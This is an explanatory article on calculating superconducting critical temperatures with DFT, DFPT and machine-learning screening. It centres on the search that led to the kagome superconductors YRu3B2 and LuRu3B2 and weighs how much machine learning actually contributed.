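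As in the simpler BCS formula, small errors in the coupling become large errors in Tc, especially when the coupling is weak. If the true λ is 0.37, a calculated value 10% too high raises the predicted Tc from 0.6 K to 1.06 K, an error of nearly 80%. At λ = 1.0, the same 10% error raises Tc by only about 15%. Tc is also more sensitive to μ* when the coupling is weak. Raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers Tc by about a quarter at λ = 1.0, but by 85% at λ = 0.37. This sensitivity makes predictions around 1 K among the hardest to get right, and it probably helps to explain why theorists have been so successful with the high-pressure hydrides, whose coupling is very strong.

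An error in ω_log affects Tc less than an error in λ, because Tc is proportional to ω_log. Slower vibrations lower ω_log but also raise λ, since the integral for λ divides by ω. Materials can therefore reach the same Tc with different combinations of the two. Cerqueira and colleagues calculated a Tc of about 16 to 17 K for both Ti3Te, with λ = 1.04 and ω_log = 187 K, and KB6, with λ = 0.56 and ω_log = 803 K. KB6 has fast vibrations because boron is light and forms stiff bonds.

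### Imaginary phonon modes

Sometimes the calculation produces an imaginary phonon mode, a vibration whose frequency is an imaginary number. When atoms move a distance Q along a normal vibration of frequency ω, their energy rises by ½ω²Q², and a force pulls them back. If the energy falls instead, ω² is negative, so its square root ω is imaginary. No force then pulls the atoms back. They are balanced like a ball on top of a hill, and the slightest push sends them towards a different arrangement.

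An imaginary phonon mode shows that moving the compound's atoms from their assumed positions would lower its energy. The distance to the convex hull does not reveal this instability, because it only compares the compound's energy with that of competing phases.

Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues (2022), in *The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals*, sort the causes of imaginary modes into numerical mistakes, physics missing from the calculation, and real instabilities. In one bismuth tin oxide, an imaginary mode vanished when they used a larger block of crystal, so it was an artefact. In lead titanate (PbTiO3), the imaginary mode reflects a real instability. The crystal has a simple cubic structure only above 763 K, and as it cools below that temperature, its atoms shift in the direction the mode indicates.

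LaRu3Si2, a superconducting relative of YRu3B2, is another real case. In *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found imaginary modes in its ideal structure, which has a perfect kagome lattice. When they moved the atoms along one of these modes and let them settle, the lattice became slightly distorted, with lower energy and no imaginary modes. This distorted structure matched the one found by X-ray measurements between 400 and 620 K. The team warned that a λ or Tc calculated for the ideal structure would have no physical meaning.

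The integral for λ cannot include imaginary frequencies. Even a real frequency can inflate λ if it is very low, because a mode's contribution can grow without limit as its frequency approaches zero. In the dataset of Cerqueira and colleagues, most of the compounds with exceptionally high Tc were false positives of this kind.

To save time, searches therefore discard compounds with imaginary modes before calculating the coupling, usually after a quick phonon calculation on a coarse grid. Cerqueira and colleagues made an exception for a few very weak imaginary modes, which typically come from rounding errors. Of more than 4,000 hydrogen compounds that Chen and Yildirim examined at a pressure of 200 gigapascals, only 133 passed.

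It also removes some real superconductors. Bercx and colleagues tested their procedure on 32 well-known ones, and it missed seven, two of them because of imaginary modes. One of these was niobium nitride, which superconducts at 16 K. Real crystals of it always lack a few nitrogen atoms, and this disorder seems to stabilise them, but the calculation assumed a perfect crystal. SuperC's search also passed over LuRu3B2 at first because of weak imaginary modes.

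Chen and Yildirim suggest ranking unstable structures by a different average of the Eliashberg function, one that stays finite when a frequency reaches zero. Calculating it for H3S took about 8 core-hours instead of 200. It can't give a Tc, but it can help identify structures that might be worth stabilising by changing the pressure or composition.

### What the method leaves out

The method covers only pairing by phonons, so a search based on it would not find a new family of unconventional superconductors.

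Magnetism is a problem even among conventional superconductors. The two electrons in a Cooper pair have opposite spins, and magnetism tends to align spins. Searches remove compounds that are magnetic in DFT calculations, but those calculations can be wrong. When Bercx and colleagues rechecked their 30 best new candidates with a more elaborate method, they found that 11 might be magnetic. Some nonmagnetic metals still have spin fluctuations, which are brief, local alignments of spins that weaken pairing. Cerqueira and colleagues calculated a Tc of 24.9 K for vanadium, which superconducts at about 5 K, and they attribute the difference to spin fluctuations.

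The picture of atoms on springs also fails when atoms move far from their resting places, as light ones like hydrogen often do. Physicists call this motion anharmonic. For palladium hydride (PdH), Cerqueira and colleagues calculated a critical temperature of 37 K using the spring picture, whereas an earlier calculation that included anharmonic motion gave about 5 K.

McMillan's formula also assumes that the attraction is equally strong for all electrons at the Fermi level. In MgB2 it isn't, and Bercx and colleagues calculated a critical temperature of only 16.5 K when they averaged over all of them. When they treated groups of electrons separately, they got 40.8 K, close to the measured 39 K. This second method needs a lot of memory, and 47 of their 157 attempts to use it failed.

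The last quantity, μ*, can be calculated, but doing so is too demanding for a large search, so physicists pick a value. Cerqueira and colleagues chose 0.10 and called the choice arbitrary. *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives 0.10 as the usual value. Bozier and colleagues used 0.125, and Bercx and colleagues 0.13. For niobium, Bozier and colleagues obtained a λ that agreed well with experiment but a Tc of 16 K instead of 9.2 K, and they attribute the difference to a μ* that was too low. Gibson and colleagues chose 0.21 for their hafnium compounds because it gave the right Tc for the parent compound, Be2Nb3. This approach is sensible, but it requires an existing measurement of a close relative.

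The table compares the most detailed calculations of Bercx and colleagues with measurements.

| Material | Calculated Tc | Measured Tc | Probable main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MgB2 | 40.8 K | 39.0 K | (small error) |
| RuO2 | 34.0 K | below 0.3 K | not identified |
| PdH | 30.1 K | 8.5–11.0 K | anharmonic motion |
| Vanadium | 29.1 K | 4.7–5.1 K | spin fluctuations |
| Niobium | 21.2 K | 9.2 K | μ* too low |

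NCCR MARVEL described the project's agreement with experiment as good. That is fair for predicting whether a material superconducts at all, since 70 of the 76 compounds that the team could match to experiments did. This success rate may be inflated, though, because researchers seldom publish their failures. The calculated temperatures are much less accurate. Bercx and colleagues list the 30 experimentally tested compounds with the highest calculated Tc. The calculated value was too high for all 30, and by more than a factor of two for 22 of them.

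Measured critical temperatures are often lower than predicted, partly because of how compounds are chosen for testing. If a calculation is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the compounds with the highest predictions will mostly be those it overestimated. Any search that sends these compounds to the laboratory will therefore usually find lower critical temperatures than predicted, even if the method is right on average.

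## How does machine learning speed up the calculation?

A full calculation of Tc can take hundreds of core-hours for a single compound, while a trained machine-learning model can estimate it in seconds. The estimate isn't accurate enough to replace the calculation, so researchers use it to choose which compounds to calculate. They apply the model to every suitable compound in a database and run DFPT only on those with a high predicted Tc. They then use the results to train the next model.

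### What a model learns from finished calculations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train one, researchers feed in descriptions of compounds whose Tc they have already calculated and compare the outputs with the calculated values. A training program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to reduce the error. The researchers set some compounds aside for testing, because a model can reproduce its training data perfectly and still predict new compounds badly.

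The model relies on regularities in the data instead of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. In the dataset of Cerqueira and colleagues, for example, compounds containing molybdenum have critical temperatures above 5 K nearly twice as often as the average compound. Such regularities help only with compounds that resemble those in the training data.

Many of these models are graph neural networks. The network links each atom to its neighbours in the crystal and represents each atom by a list of numbers, which at first describes only the element. It then updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. After several rounds, a boron atom in a metal has different numbers from one in an insulator. Finally, the network combines the numbers for all the atoms into one prediction for the crystal.

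The computing time for a prediction depends mostly on what the model needs as input. The composition and crystal structure of a known compound are already in databases. The density of states requires an ordinary DFT calculation, and the phonon frequencies require part of the DFPT calculation that the model is supposed to avoid. Better inputs give better predictions, so some searches apply a fast model to every candidate and a slower one to the candidates that pass.

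### The workflow of Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques

SuperC's method of searching for kagome superconductors goes back to a 2023 paper by Cerqueira and colleagues, including Miguel Marques, whose group at Ruhr University Bochum is now part of SuperC. They started from Alexandria, the Marques group's open database of DFT calculations, and kept compounds within 50 meV per atom of the convex hull. They removed insulators, semiconductors, magnetic compounds and metals with very few electron states at the Fermi level.

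The team also required a Debye temperature above 300 K, because the best superconductors tend to have fast vibrations. Alexandria did not contain Debye temperatures, so they trained a separate network on 10,987 values from another source. The network's average error was 25 K, compared with 133 K for always guessing the average.

They started the calculations with the compounds that no other compound beat on both density of states and Debye temperature, then worked down the ranking. To save computing time, they took only fairly symmetrical crystals with at most eight atoms in the unit cell. For variety, they added some compounds with very small unit cells from further down the ranking. They also recalculated compounds from earlier studies of two crystal families.

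This produced a training set of 6,912 compounds without significant imaginary phonon modes. The calculated Tc was above 5 K for 678 of them and above 10 K for 214. The team tried several models, and the best was a neural network called MODNet. Its inputs were the structure, the composition, the density of states at the Fermi level and the estimated Debye temperature. It predicted λ, ω_log and Tc together, and training gave equal weight to the errors in all three. The final model combined the five best versions.

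The team then applied the model to 191,528 metals and ran DFPT on those with a predicted Tc above 5 K. These calculations and the training set together gave 545 compounds with a calculated Tc above 10 K. The model had suggested about 60% of them. Some candidates were unstable or not superconducting when the team repeated the calculation with finer grids, so the true number is probably somewhat lower.

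### How many calculations the model saves

Cerqueira and colleagues divided the 191,528 metals into three groups by symmetry, unit cell size and distance to the hull. The last column of the table shows how many stable compounds they had to calculate for each one they found with a transition temperature above 5 K.

| Compounds | Screened by the model | Calculated and stable | Tc above 5 K | Calculations per find |
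|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, chosen without the model | none | 6,912 | 678 | 10.2 |
| Trigonal, hexagonal or cubic, up to 8 atoms, within 50 meV of the hull | 108,771 | 514 | 209 | 2.5 |
| Trigonal, hexagonal or cubic, up to 5 atoms, 50–100 meV above the hull | 65,288 | 721 | 549 | 1.3 |
| Orthorhombic or tetragonal, up to 5 atoms, within 50 meV of the hull | 17,469 | 114 | 72 | 1.6 |
| All compounds chosen with the model | 191,528 | 1,349 | 830 | 1.6 |

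About 10% of the training set had critical temperatures above 5 K, compared with 62% of the compounds chosen with the model. (The paper gives an average of 65%, which doesn't match its counts.) At the training set's rate, finding 830 such superconductors would have taken about 8,500 calculations instead of 1,349. By this measure, the model made the search about six times as efficient.

The gain was smaller, about fourfold, for the compounds in the second row of the table, many of which a laboratory has a good chance of making. The success rate was highest for the less stable compounds, but the model may not be the only reason. Strong electron-phonon coupling often accompanies instability, so there may have been more superconductors among them to begin with. Nobody ran the calculations on a random sample of these compounds, which would have settled the question.

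The table also leaves out compounds found to have imaginary phonon modes. Finding these modes takes computing time, and using a model to search for strong coupling may well select more of these compounds than random choice would.

The speedup is much larger when measured against calculating every compound. The team completed 1,349 calculations on stable compounds instead of attempting 191,528, or about 1 in 140. But calculating every compound would also have found the superconductors that the model missed. The team did not run DFPT on compounds with a predicted Tc below 5 K, so we can't tell from its results how many superconductors the model missed.

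### Why a small average error can mislead

For the compounds in the three groups that the team checked with DFPT, the model's Tc predictions were off by 2.74 K on average. The compounds' average Tc was 8.07 K, so predicting 0 K for all of them would have given an average error about three times as large.

In the training set, however, most compounds have a Tc near zero, and the average is only 1.63 K. A program that always predicted 0 K would therefore have an average error of 1.63 K on this set. It would look better than the real model even though it would never find a superconductor.

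Cerqueira and colleagues also considered a program that always predicts 1.63 K. They give its error on the checked compounds as 5.56 K, but it must be at least 6.44 K, the difference between 1.63 K and those compounds' average Tc. The model is clearly better in either case. An earlier model by Choudhary and Garrity had an average error of 1.84 K, but the average Tc in its training data was 2.72 K. Relative to average Tc, its error was about twice that of the 2023 model.

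A measure called R² avoids some of this confusion. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a program that always gives the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

*Accelerating superconductor discovery through tempered deep learning of the electron-phonon spectral function* (Gibson, Hire and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple linear model that predicts Tc from the density of states and the phonon frequencies. The model's average error was 2.84 K, similar to that of published neural networks. But it did slightly worse than guessing the average Tc every time. Its R² was −0.08, while guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect model gives 1.

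For a search, precision and recall are more useful than either of these. Precision is the share of selected compounds that are superconductors according to DFPT, and recall is the share of all such superconductors that the model selects. The 62% above is a precision. Researchers can usually raise precision by selecting only compounds with a very high predicted Tc, but this lowers recall.

### Learning the Eliashberg function

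Gibson and his co-workers at the University of Florida trained a network called BETE-NET to predict the Eliashberg function instead of Tc. Researchers can then calculate λ and ω_log from the function as usual, choose μ* afterwards, and see at which frequencies the model is wrong.

The main difficulty was the lack of data. The team submitted 1,600 DFPT calculations, of which 1,265 finished. It discarded 399 because of imaginary phonon modes and another 48 for other faults, such as physically impossible negative values in the Eliashberg function. That left 818 materials, very few for a neural network.

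To get more out of the training data, the team used an equivariant network, which has the effect of rotations built in, so it doesn't have to learn that a rotated crystal is the same crystal. The team also trained 100 networks on different random samples of the data and averaged their predictions.

The team also trained the networks for much longer than usual. The error on unseen materials first fell, then rose as the networks memorised their training data. Training would normally stop at this point, but when it continued, the error fell again and the predictions of λ became better than at the first minimum. Machine-learning researchers call this double descent, and they don't fully understand why it happens.

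With only the crystal structure as input, BETE-NET predicted Tc with an average error of 2.5 K and λ with an R² of 0.19. Adding phonon frequencies from DFT reduced the error to 2.1 K and raised the R² to as much as 0.37. The model also tended to underestimate the coupling to slow vibrations, and therefore λ in the materials with the strongest coupling, which are the most important ones to find.

Even so, Gibson and colleagues could use the model to select materials. The test set contained 33 materials with a calculated Tc above 5 K. With predictions based on structure alone and a threshold of 5.8 K, every choice was correct, but they found only 15% of these superconductors. With coarse phonon data added and a threshold of 2.9 K, 88% of their choices were correct and they found 43%.

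Training on more data improved the predictions considerably. In 2025 Gibson and colleagues trained a successor, BEE-NET, on the roughly 7,000 calculations of Cerqueira and colleagues. With coarse phonon data, it reached an R² of 0.80 for λ and an average error in Tc of 0.87 K. The two models were tested on different materials, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement in predicting λ is too large to dismiss.

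The BEE-NET search covered 1.3 million candidates, most of them generated by swapping elements in known crystals. The last stage took 866 full DFPT calculations and found 741 stable metals with a Tc above 5 K, or about 1.2 calculations per metal found. That ratio excludes the coarse-grid phonon calculations first run on about 4,500 compounds. It may also exclude nearly 300 full calculations that failed to finish, since 1,151 compounds qualified for the last stage. In tests, the model that did the first round of selection found only about half of the superconductors. These misses matter less when there are far more candidates than anyone can make, but they might include the best compounds.

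Another approach stays closer to the physics by predicting the electrons' Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that determines their energies and states. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (2026), a review of AI in nanophotonics, describes a network called HamEPC that predicts both the Hamiltonian and how it changes when atoms move. Researchers can use these predictions to calculate the electron-phonon coupling without repeating the full DFT procedure.

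### Relaxing structures in seconds

Machine learning also speeds up an earlier step, in which the atoms are moved to their resting positions. When researchers create a new compound by swapping elements, the atoms are no longer at rest, and DFT has to recalculate the forces after each move. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. It is trained on DFT calculations for many arrangements of atoms, including ones far from rest. It can relax a structure in seconds. It can also give phonon frequencies, but not the electron-phonon coupling, because it doesn't describe the electrons.

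Potentials are better at finding the atoms' resting positions than at judging stability. When Gibson and colleagues gave BEE-NET structures relaxed with a potential called M3GNet instead of DFT, its error in Tc rose by only 0.04 K. But M3GNet underestimated the distance to the convex hull by about 140 meV per atom, which is more than the maximum distance many searches allow. Of 5,600 compounds that seemed stable enough, only 1,300 remained after DFT calculations.

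Marques's group found the same weakness and a way around it. In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) relaxed tens of millions of structures with M3GNet and compared ways of choosing which to check with DFT. Of the structures chosen at random, 36% were within 100 meV per atom of the hull, compared with 46% of those chosen by M3GNet's energies. They then trained a graph neural network called ALIGNN to predict the DFT distance to the hull from the M3GNet structure, and choosing by its predictions raised the share to 98%. ALIGNN is more accurate partly because it only needs to describe relaxed structures, while a potential must also work for all the positions atoms pass through as they relax.

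In the group's current workflow, a generative model called Matra-Genoa proposes new crystal structures much as a language model produces text. A newer potential, Orb-v2, relaxes the structures, ALIGNN estimates their stability, and DFT checks the most promising ones. Ninety-nine percent of the compounds that reached DFT were within 100 meV per atom of the hull. Cavignac and colleagues generated 119 million structures and added 1.3 million compounds to Alexandria, including 74,000 new stable ones.

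### The models and data in late 2026

Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, report that the group's data in Alexandria included about 145,000 electron-phonon calculations as of 28 October, roughly 20 times as many as the 2023 training set. The database also includes more than 400 million candidate structures relaxed with machine-learned potentials. That is about 2,800 candidates for every electron-phonon calculation, so fast models are the only practical way to search most of them.

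The current model for Tc belongs to a family of graph neural networks called Tuga-SP. Its average error is 1.35 K when it uses only the structure and 1.11 K when it also uses the density of states. The 2023 model had an average error of 2.74 K, but the group tested it on different compounds, so the drop in error does not by itself show how much the models have improved.

The 2023 model used the density of states only as a single number, its value at the Fermi level. The new one uses 21 values for each type of electron orbital on each atom, at energies within 1 electronvolt of the Fermi level. *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks*, from the same group, tested this larger input on 34,880 compounds. The average error fell from 1.27 K to 0.98 K, about as much as it would with 1.8 times the training data. The same input also reduced the errors of ALIGNN and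 BEE-NET by 21 to 24%. ALIGNN did slightly better than the group's own network, so the input seems to matter at least as much as the network's design.

An average error of about 1 K still allows large errors for the best superconductors. The model predicted 9.5 K for MgB2, which was not in its training data. The corresponding calculation gives about 17 K, which is still far below the measured 39 K. A search using this prediction would still have selected MgB2 for DFPT, since 9.5 K is well above the usual threshold of 5 K, but the prediction alone would not have identified it as the best conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure.

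Pires and colleagues have also connected the database and models to Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, which can write database queries and request predictions. The agent receives each model's typical error along with its results. The group has demonstrated the agent on solar-cell materials and a new barium sulfide, but not yet on superconductors.

### Models trained on measured temperatures

Other researchers train models on measured values of Tc instead of calculated ones. Most use SuperCon, a database that Japan's National Institute for Materials Science compiles from published experiments. It includes cuprates and other unconventional superconductors, for which nobody can calculate Tc reliably. The measurements also reflect the effects of magnetism, disorder and electron repulsion, which large DFPT searches treat crudely or leave out.

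The data need a lot of cleaning. Adiga and Waghmare (2025), in *Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning*, found duplicates, unknown oxygen contents and formulas with obvious typos, including a cuprate with 6,050 oxygen atoms. A widely used 2018 version listed 3,916 compounds with a Tc of 0 K that were missing from the latest release. Some were superconductors, and it seems someone had entered zeros for missing values. After checking the original papers, Adiga and Waghmare could restore only 1,337 of them.

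The cleaned dataset has 13,731 compounds, with an average Tc of 21.2 K. The model trained on it is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Using only a compound's chemical composition, it first predicts whether the compound superconducts and, if so, predicts its Tc. On test compounds, the average error was 5.6 K and the R² was 0.87.

That R² is higher than BEE-NET's, but this doesn't mean the model is better at finding new superconductors. About a third of the compounds are cuprates, many with a high Tc, so a model can get a high R² largely by identifying a compound's family. A version with only five inputs, such as the largest orbital radius of any element in the compound, did almost as well. Many entries are also slight variations on the same compound. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the test is easier than a real search.

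The set also contains few non-superconductors, only 1,584 of the 13,731 compounds. The model classified 93% of the test compounds correctly, but labelling every compound a superconductor would have been right about 88% of the time. Adiga and Waghmare also tested the model on more than 20 recently discovered superconductors. It correctly identified all of them, but this test could not reveal false positives.

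The model's ten highest predictions among about 13,700 known metals were all cuprates, four of which were already known to superconduct. This shows that the model has learned something real about cuprates, but also that such a model strongly favours the families it was trained on.

A model that uses only a compound's composition also has to predict the same Tc for every structure of that compound. For LiMoN2, Cerqueira and colleagues calculated a Tc of 46 K in one structure and 22 K in another.

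Calculated data avoid several of these problems. Every compound has a definite structure, the calculations can all use the same settings, and the data include compounds that don't superconduct. But the data can still contain mistakes. Gibson and colleagues found that 9% of the materials in an earlier calculated dataset had impossible negative values in the Eliashberg function, and that nearly 8% were duplicates.

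A more basic limitation is that a model trained on DFPT results can only predict what DFPT would give. If the calculation overestimates Tc because it ignores spin fluctuations or assumes too low a μ*, the model will learn to overestimate it too, and training on more DFPT data won't correct the error.

Combining the two kinds of data might help. *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks* suggests adding the density of states to models trained on measurements, because the density of states helps most when data are scarce. Researchers would need the crystal structure of each compound in SuperCon, but many of these compounds are chemically disordered and hard to represent with the small, perfectly repeating cells that DFT databases use.

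## How were the two compounds chosen, and what part did machine learning play?

SuperC chose YRu3B2 by searching a single family of crystals. LuRu3B2 belongs to the same family, but SuperC had rejected it in that search. SuperC says machine learning accelerated the search, but almost all the steps it has published are ordinary quantum-mechanical calculations.

### A search through one family of crystals

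The search started from LaRu3Si2, which has the highest Tc of any known kagome material, about 7 K. Deng and colleagues, including Törmä and Marques, reported the search in March 2025 in a theoretical study of the compound. They had calculated that removing about one electron from each unit cell would raise the compound's Tc by around 50%. A chemist can remove electrons by replacing an element with one that supplies fewer, so the team looked for compounds with the same structure but different elements.

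The crystal has two kinds of layer that alternate. In one, ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice. In the other, silicon atoms form a honeycomb with a lanthanum atom in the middle of each hexagon. For every lanthanum atom there are three ruthenium and two silicon atoms, so physicists call this the 1:3:2 family. Replacing lanthanum with yttrium and silicon with boron gives YRu3B2.

The team tried every combination of elements up to bismuth (element 83) in the three positions, which gives about 550,000 arrangements of three different elements. They kept the 3,063 compounds that were metallic, nonmagnetic and within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull.

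The team then ran DFPT on all of them, calculating the phonons directly for a grid of waves and interpolating between them. It rejected any compound with an imaginary mode in a directly calculated wave. If an imaginary mode appeared only in the interpolation, the team kept the compound but flagged it as possibly unstable.

| Stage of the search | Compounds left | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Three different elements, up to bismuth | up to about 550,000 | Trying every combination |
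| Metallic, nonmagnetic and within 100 meV per atom of the hull | 3,063 | Comparison with the Alexandria database |
| Predicted Tc above 1 K | 428 | DFPT on all 3,063 |
| Predicted Tc above 5 K | 58 | The same DFPT results |

In their abstract, Deng and colleagues call all 3,063 compounds stable. They use the word loosely, because the limit allows compounds well above the hull and the team had not yet checked the phonons when it arrived at this number. The highest predicted transition temperatures, up to 15 K, were for compounds whose kagome layer contains no transition metal. These compounds typically lie about 50 meV above the hull, and those within 30 meV of it are predicted to reach only 3 K.

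There were 85 compounds with a predicted Tc above 1 K within 30 meV of the hull. YRu3B2 was on the hull, and its predicted Tc of 6.8 K was the ninth highest of the 85. Albu Mustaf and colleagues don't explain why they picked it, but it was a sensible choice. Five of the eight compounds above it contain thulium, erbium, cerium, praseodymium or terbium, rare-earth elements that often make a compound magnetic. A sixth, LaIr3Ga2, was already a known superconductor. That leaves only SrIr3Ni2 and LuRh3B2 ahead of YRu3B2. Chemists had also known how to make YRu3B2 since 1980.

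### Where machine learning could have come in

Albu Mustaf and colleagues call this a machine-learning-accelerated screening of the entire 1:3:2 family and refer to the March 2025 study for the details. But they don't name a model, and Deng and colleagues don't describe one in their account of the search. No model predicted Tc to decide which compounds to study with DFPT calculations. Using a model that way was the central step in the 2023 search by Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques, and Cerqueira and Marques also worked on the kagome search.

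Machine learning may have helped earlier, to cut the half a million combinations to 3,063. Marques's group usually relaxes new structures with a machine-learned potential and estimates their distance to the hull with a second model before running DFT. According to Cavignac and colleagues, compounds go on to DFT only if this estimate is below a cutoff, typically between 25 and 200 meV per atom. The 100 meV used in the kagome search is within that range.

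The group could also have managed without these models. Cavignac and colleagues list enumeration, in which researchers try every composition in a known structure, as a workable method for compounds of up to three elements. The group searched whole families with small unit cells as early as 2017. Only about 0.1% of the structures turn out to be stable, but enumeration is still practical for one structure with six atoms in its cell. The catalogue numbers of the 1:3:2 compounds in Alexandria range from about 2 million to 72 million, so the group probably added them in several batches and perhaps by more than one method.

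Machine learning also contributed indirectly through the hull. A compound's distance to the hull is only meaningful if the database, Alexandria, contains its real competitors, and learned models helped find many of the compounds there. Every search that uses Alexandria benefits from this in the same way.

The documented search therefore consists of enumeration, DFT and DFPT. The team could plausibly have used machine-learned relaxation, but there is no published evidence that a model predicted the Tc of either compound before the team chose it.

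Albu Mustaf and colleagues come close to conceding that they didn't need a machine-learning model, writing that the 1:3:2 family is "manageable with current computational methods" and that machine learning becomes more valuable in larger searches. A rough estimate supports them. At 200 core-hours per compound, the figure for H3S, DFPT on 3,063 compounds would take about 26 days on a thousand cores, compared with more than four years for 200,000 compounds. Most of the 1:3:2 compounds have more atoms in their cells than H3S, which would lengthen the calculations, but the team also used coarser grids, which would shorten them.

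### How the search missed LuRu3B2

LuRu3B2 was not among the 428 candidates. Albu Mustaf and colleagues explain that they overlooked it at first because its calculated phonons included weak imaginary modes. These modes correspond to a vibration in which the lutetium atoms move sideways within their layer, in step throughout the crystal, so the real crystal might distort slightly when cold.

To get a usable Tc, the team repeated the calculation with more electronic smearing, which blurs the boundary between filled and empty electron states. Programs that calculate the properties of metals use smearing because the results otherwise depend too much on the choice of grid. Extra smearing acts much like heating the electrons, and it can remove a weak instability caused by electrons near the Fermi level. Here it removed the imaginary modes, and the team calculated a Tc of about 3.3 K.

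Albu Mustaf and colleagues write in their abstract that the screening predicted both compounds, but in their introduction that it predicted only YRu3B2. They don't say whether they recalculated LuRu3B2 before or after making it. If they did so afterwards, they were explaining a result rather than predicting it. Even without a prediction, a chemist who had just made YRu3B2 might well have tried replacing yttrium with lutetium, since both elements give up three electrons and the repeating units of the two crystals differ in width by only 0.5%.

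LuRu3B2 was a false negative, and it has the higher measured Tc of the two. LaRu3Si2 would probably fail the same test, since its ideal structure also has imaginary modes. The test therefore seems to exclude the best superconductor in the family. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected compounds might be stable in a less symmetrical structure, and leave this question for later work. They don't say how many they rejected, so it is hard to estimate how many other superconductors the search missed.

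A separate search gives some idea of how often this happens. In *Machine-learning Guided Search for Phonon-mediated Superconductivity in Boron and Carbon Compounds* (2024), Nepal and Wang, physicists at Ames National Laboratory in Iowa, examined about 700 compounds and found imaginary modes in 146. They removed the imaginary modes from some of these by increasing the smearing, simulating pressure, or letting the atoms shift into a less symmetrical arrangement. Eight of the compounds they recovered were known superconductors. Another 53 known superconductors had no imaginary modes to begin with, so the usual rule would have excluded about one in eight of the total.

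The recovered compounds are harder to assess because the calculated Tc depends on the method used to remove the imaginary modes. For Y2C3, which has a measured Tc of 18 K, Nepal and Wang calculated 14.5 K with smearing and 21.3 K with pressure. For Ta2B, which has a measured Tc of 3.1 K, they calculated 0.34 K by letting the atoms shift.

Keeping unstable compounds can also produce false positives. Nepal and Wang calculated a transition temperature of 27 K for one form of MoB2 after extra smearing, but experimenters have found superconductivity at about that temperature only at pressures of roughly a million atmospheres. A search could reasonably put compounds with weak imaginary modes on a separate list and recalculate the most promising ones, much as SuperC eventually did with LuRu3B2.

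### The prediction behind the Gdańsk experiment

Winiarski and colleagues in the Gdańsk group, which included Robert Cava of Princeton University, write that theoretical predictions and the kagome lattice motivated them to make YRu3B2. They cite another prediction, a Tc of 2.121 K, about three times the 0.63 K they measured. It appears in Nepal and Wang's machine-learning study but did not come from machine learning.

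Nepal and Wang did use machine learning in their search. They trained two graph neural networks on DFPT results for 250 compounds, used them to predict the Tc of the compounds they had not yet calculated, and ran DFPT on some of those with the highest and lowest predictions. They then added the new results to the training data and repeated the process.

YRu3B2 seems to have been in the data from the start, so the networks learned from it and did not pick it out. Nepal and Wang first ran DFPT on compounds with published measurements, including YRu3B2, to check that the method was reliable. The predicted Tc of 2.12 K is the DFPT value on a fine grid, and a coarser grid had given 3.7 K. The networks would also have been a poor basis for choosing YRu3B2, because in the final test the better of the two had an average error of 3.5 K, more than the predicted Tc itself.

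The published measurement of YRu3B2, by Ku's group in 1980, went down to only 1.2 K. Nepal and Wang entered the result as a Tc of zero, with a note about the limit, and grouped the compound with those for which calculation and experiment disagreed. The calculation had correctly predicted that YRu3B2 superconducts, though it put Tc too high, and the 1980 experiment had not reached a low enough temperature to detect it.

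Other zeros in such tables may be wrong for the same reason. YRh3B2, for example, showed no superconductivity down to 1.5 K in a 1977 experiment, so Nepal and Wang list its measured Tc as zero. They calculated a Tc of 4.2 K, and Deng and colleagues predicted 4.6 K. Those values are clearly too high, but YRh3B2 could still superconduct below 1.5 K. Training a model on measured temperatures, with this one entered as zero, would push it to predict that YRh3B2 doesn't superconduct at all.

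### What chemists already knew

Ku's group had also found a strong hint that YRu3B2 superconducts. Besides ThRu3B2, which superconducts at 1.6 to 1.8 K, the group tested a version with half of the thorium replaced by yttrium, for which Winiarski and colleagues give a Tc of 1.4 to 1.5 K. The substitution had lowered Tc by only about 0.25 K. If replacing the other half did the same, pure YRu3B2 would superconduct at about 1.2 K, which was the lowest temperature measured.

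This simple extrapolation overestimates the real value, but it needed no quantum mechanics or machine learning, and it was a good reason to cool the sample further.

The family also includes superconductors that contain silicon. Deng and colleagues list YRu3Si2 (Tc of about 3 K), ThRu3Si2 (about 3.8 K) and CeRu3Si2 (about 1 K). YRu3Si2 differs from YRu3B2 only in containing silicon instead of boron. Superconductivity in YRu3B2 was therefore much less surprising than in the cuprates, which broke the rules chemists trusted.

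A compound related to a known superconductor may not superconduct itself, though. Winiarski and colleagues also tested YCo3B2, which has cobalt in place of ruthenium, and found no superconductivity above 0.5 K. Replacing the yttrium in YRu3B2 with thulium, erbium or dysprosium tends to make it magnetic, according to Deng and colleagues. A chemist in 1980 could have guessed that YRu3B2 might superconduct, but would have had similar reasons to try many compounds that don't.

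### How much credit machine learning deserves

Calculation can reasonably be credited with the discovery of superconductivity in YRu3B2. Deng and colleagues published their prediction about nine months before anyone reported superconductivity in the compound. The Gdańsk group also had a calculation in mind, though the group misidentified the method. YRu3B2 had been available for 45 years, and at least two of the three groups that tested it again in 2025 did so after calculations had singled it out.

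The case for machine learning is much weaker. The team applied DFPT to every compound that passed the basic checks, and it reconsidered LuRu3B2 after the search had rejected it. The discovery paper's title calls the work "machine learning-guided", which describes the consortium's general method better than what the team has documented here. Some news reports went further than the title by crediting AI with finding both compounds.

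SuperC could strengthen the case by publishing how many of the half a million combinations went through machine-learned relaxation and how many DFT calculations this saved. It could also run one of its Tc models on the 3,063 compounds, excluding any in the training data. DFPT results already exist for these compounds, so the test would show how many DFPT calculations the model would have saved and which superconductors it would have missed.

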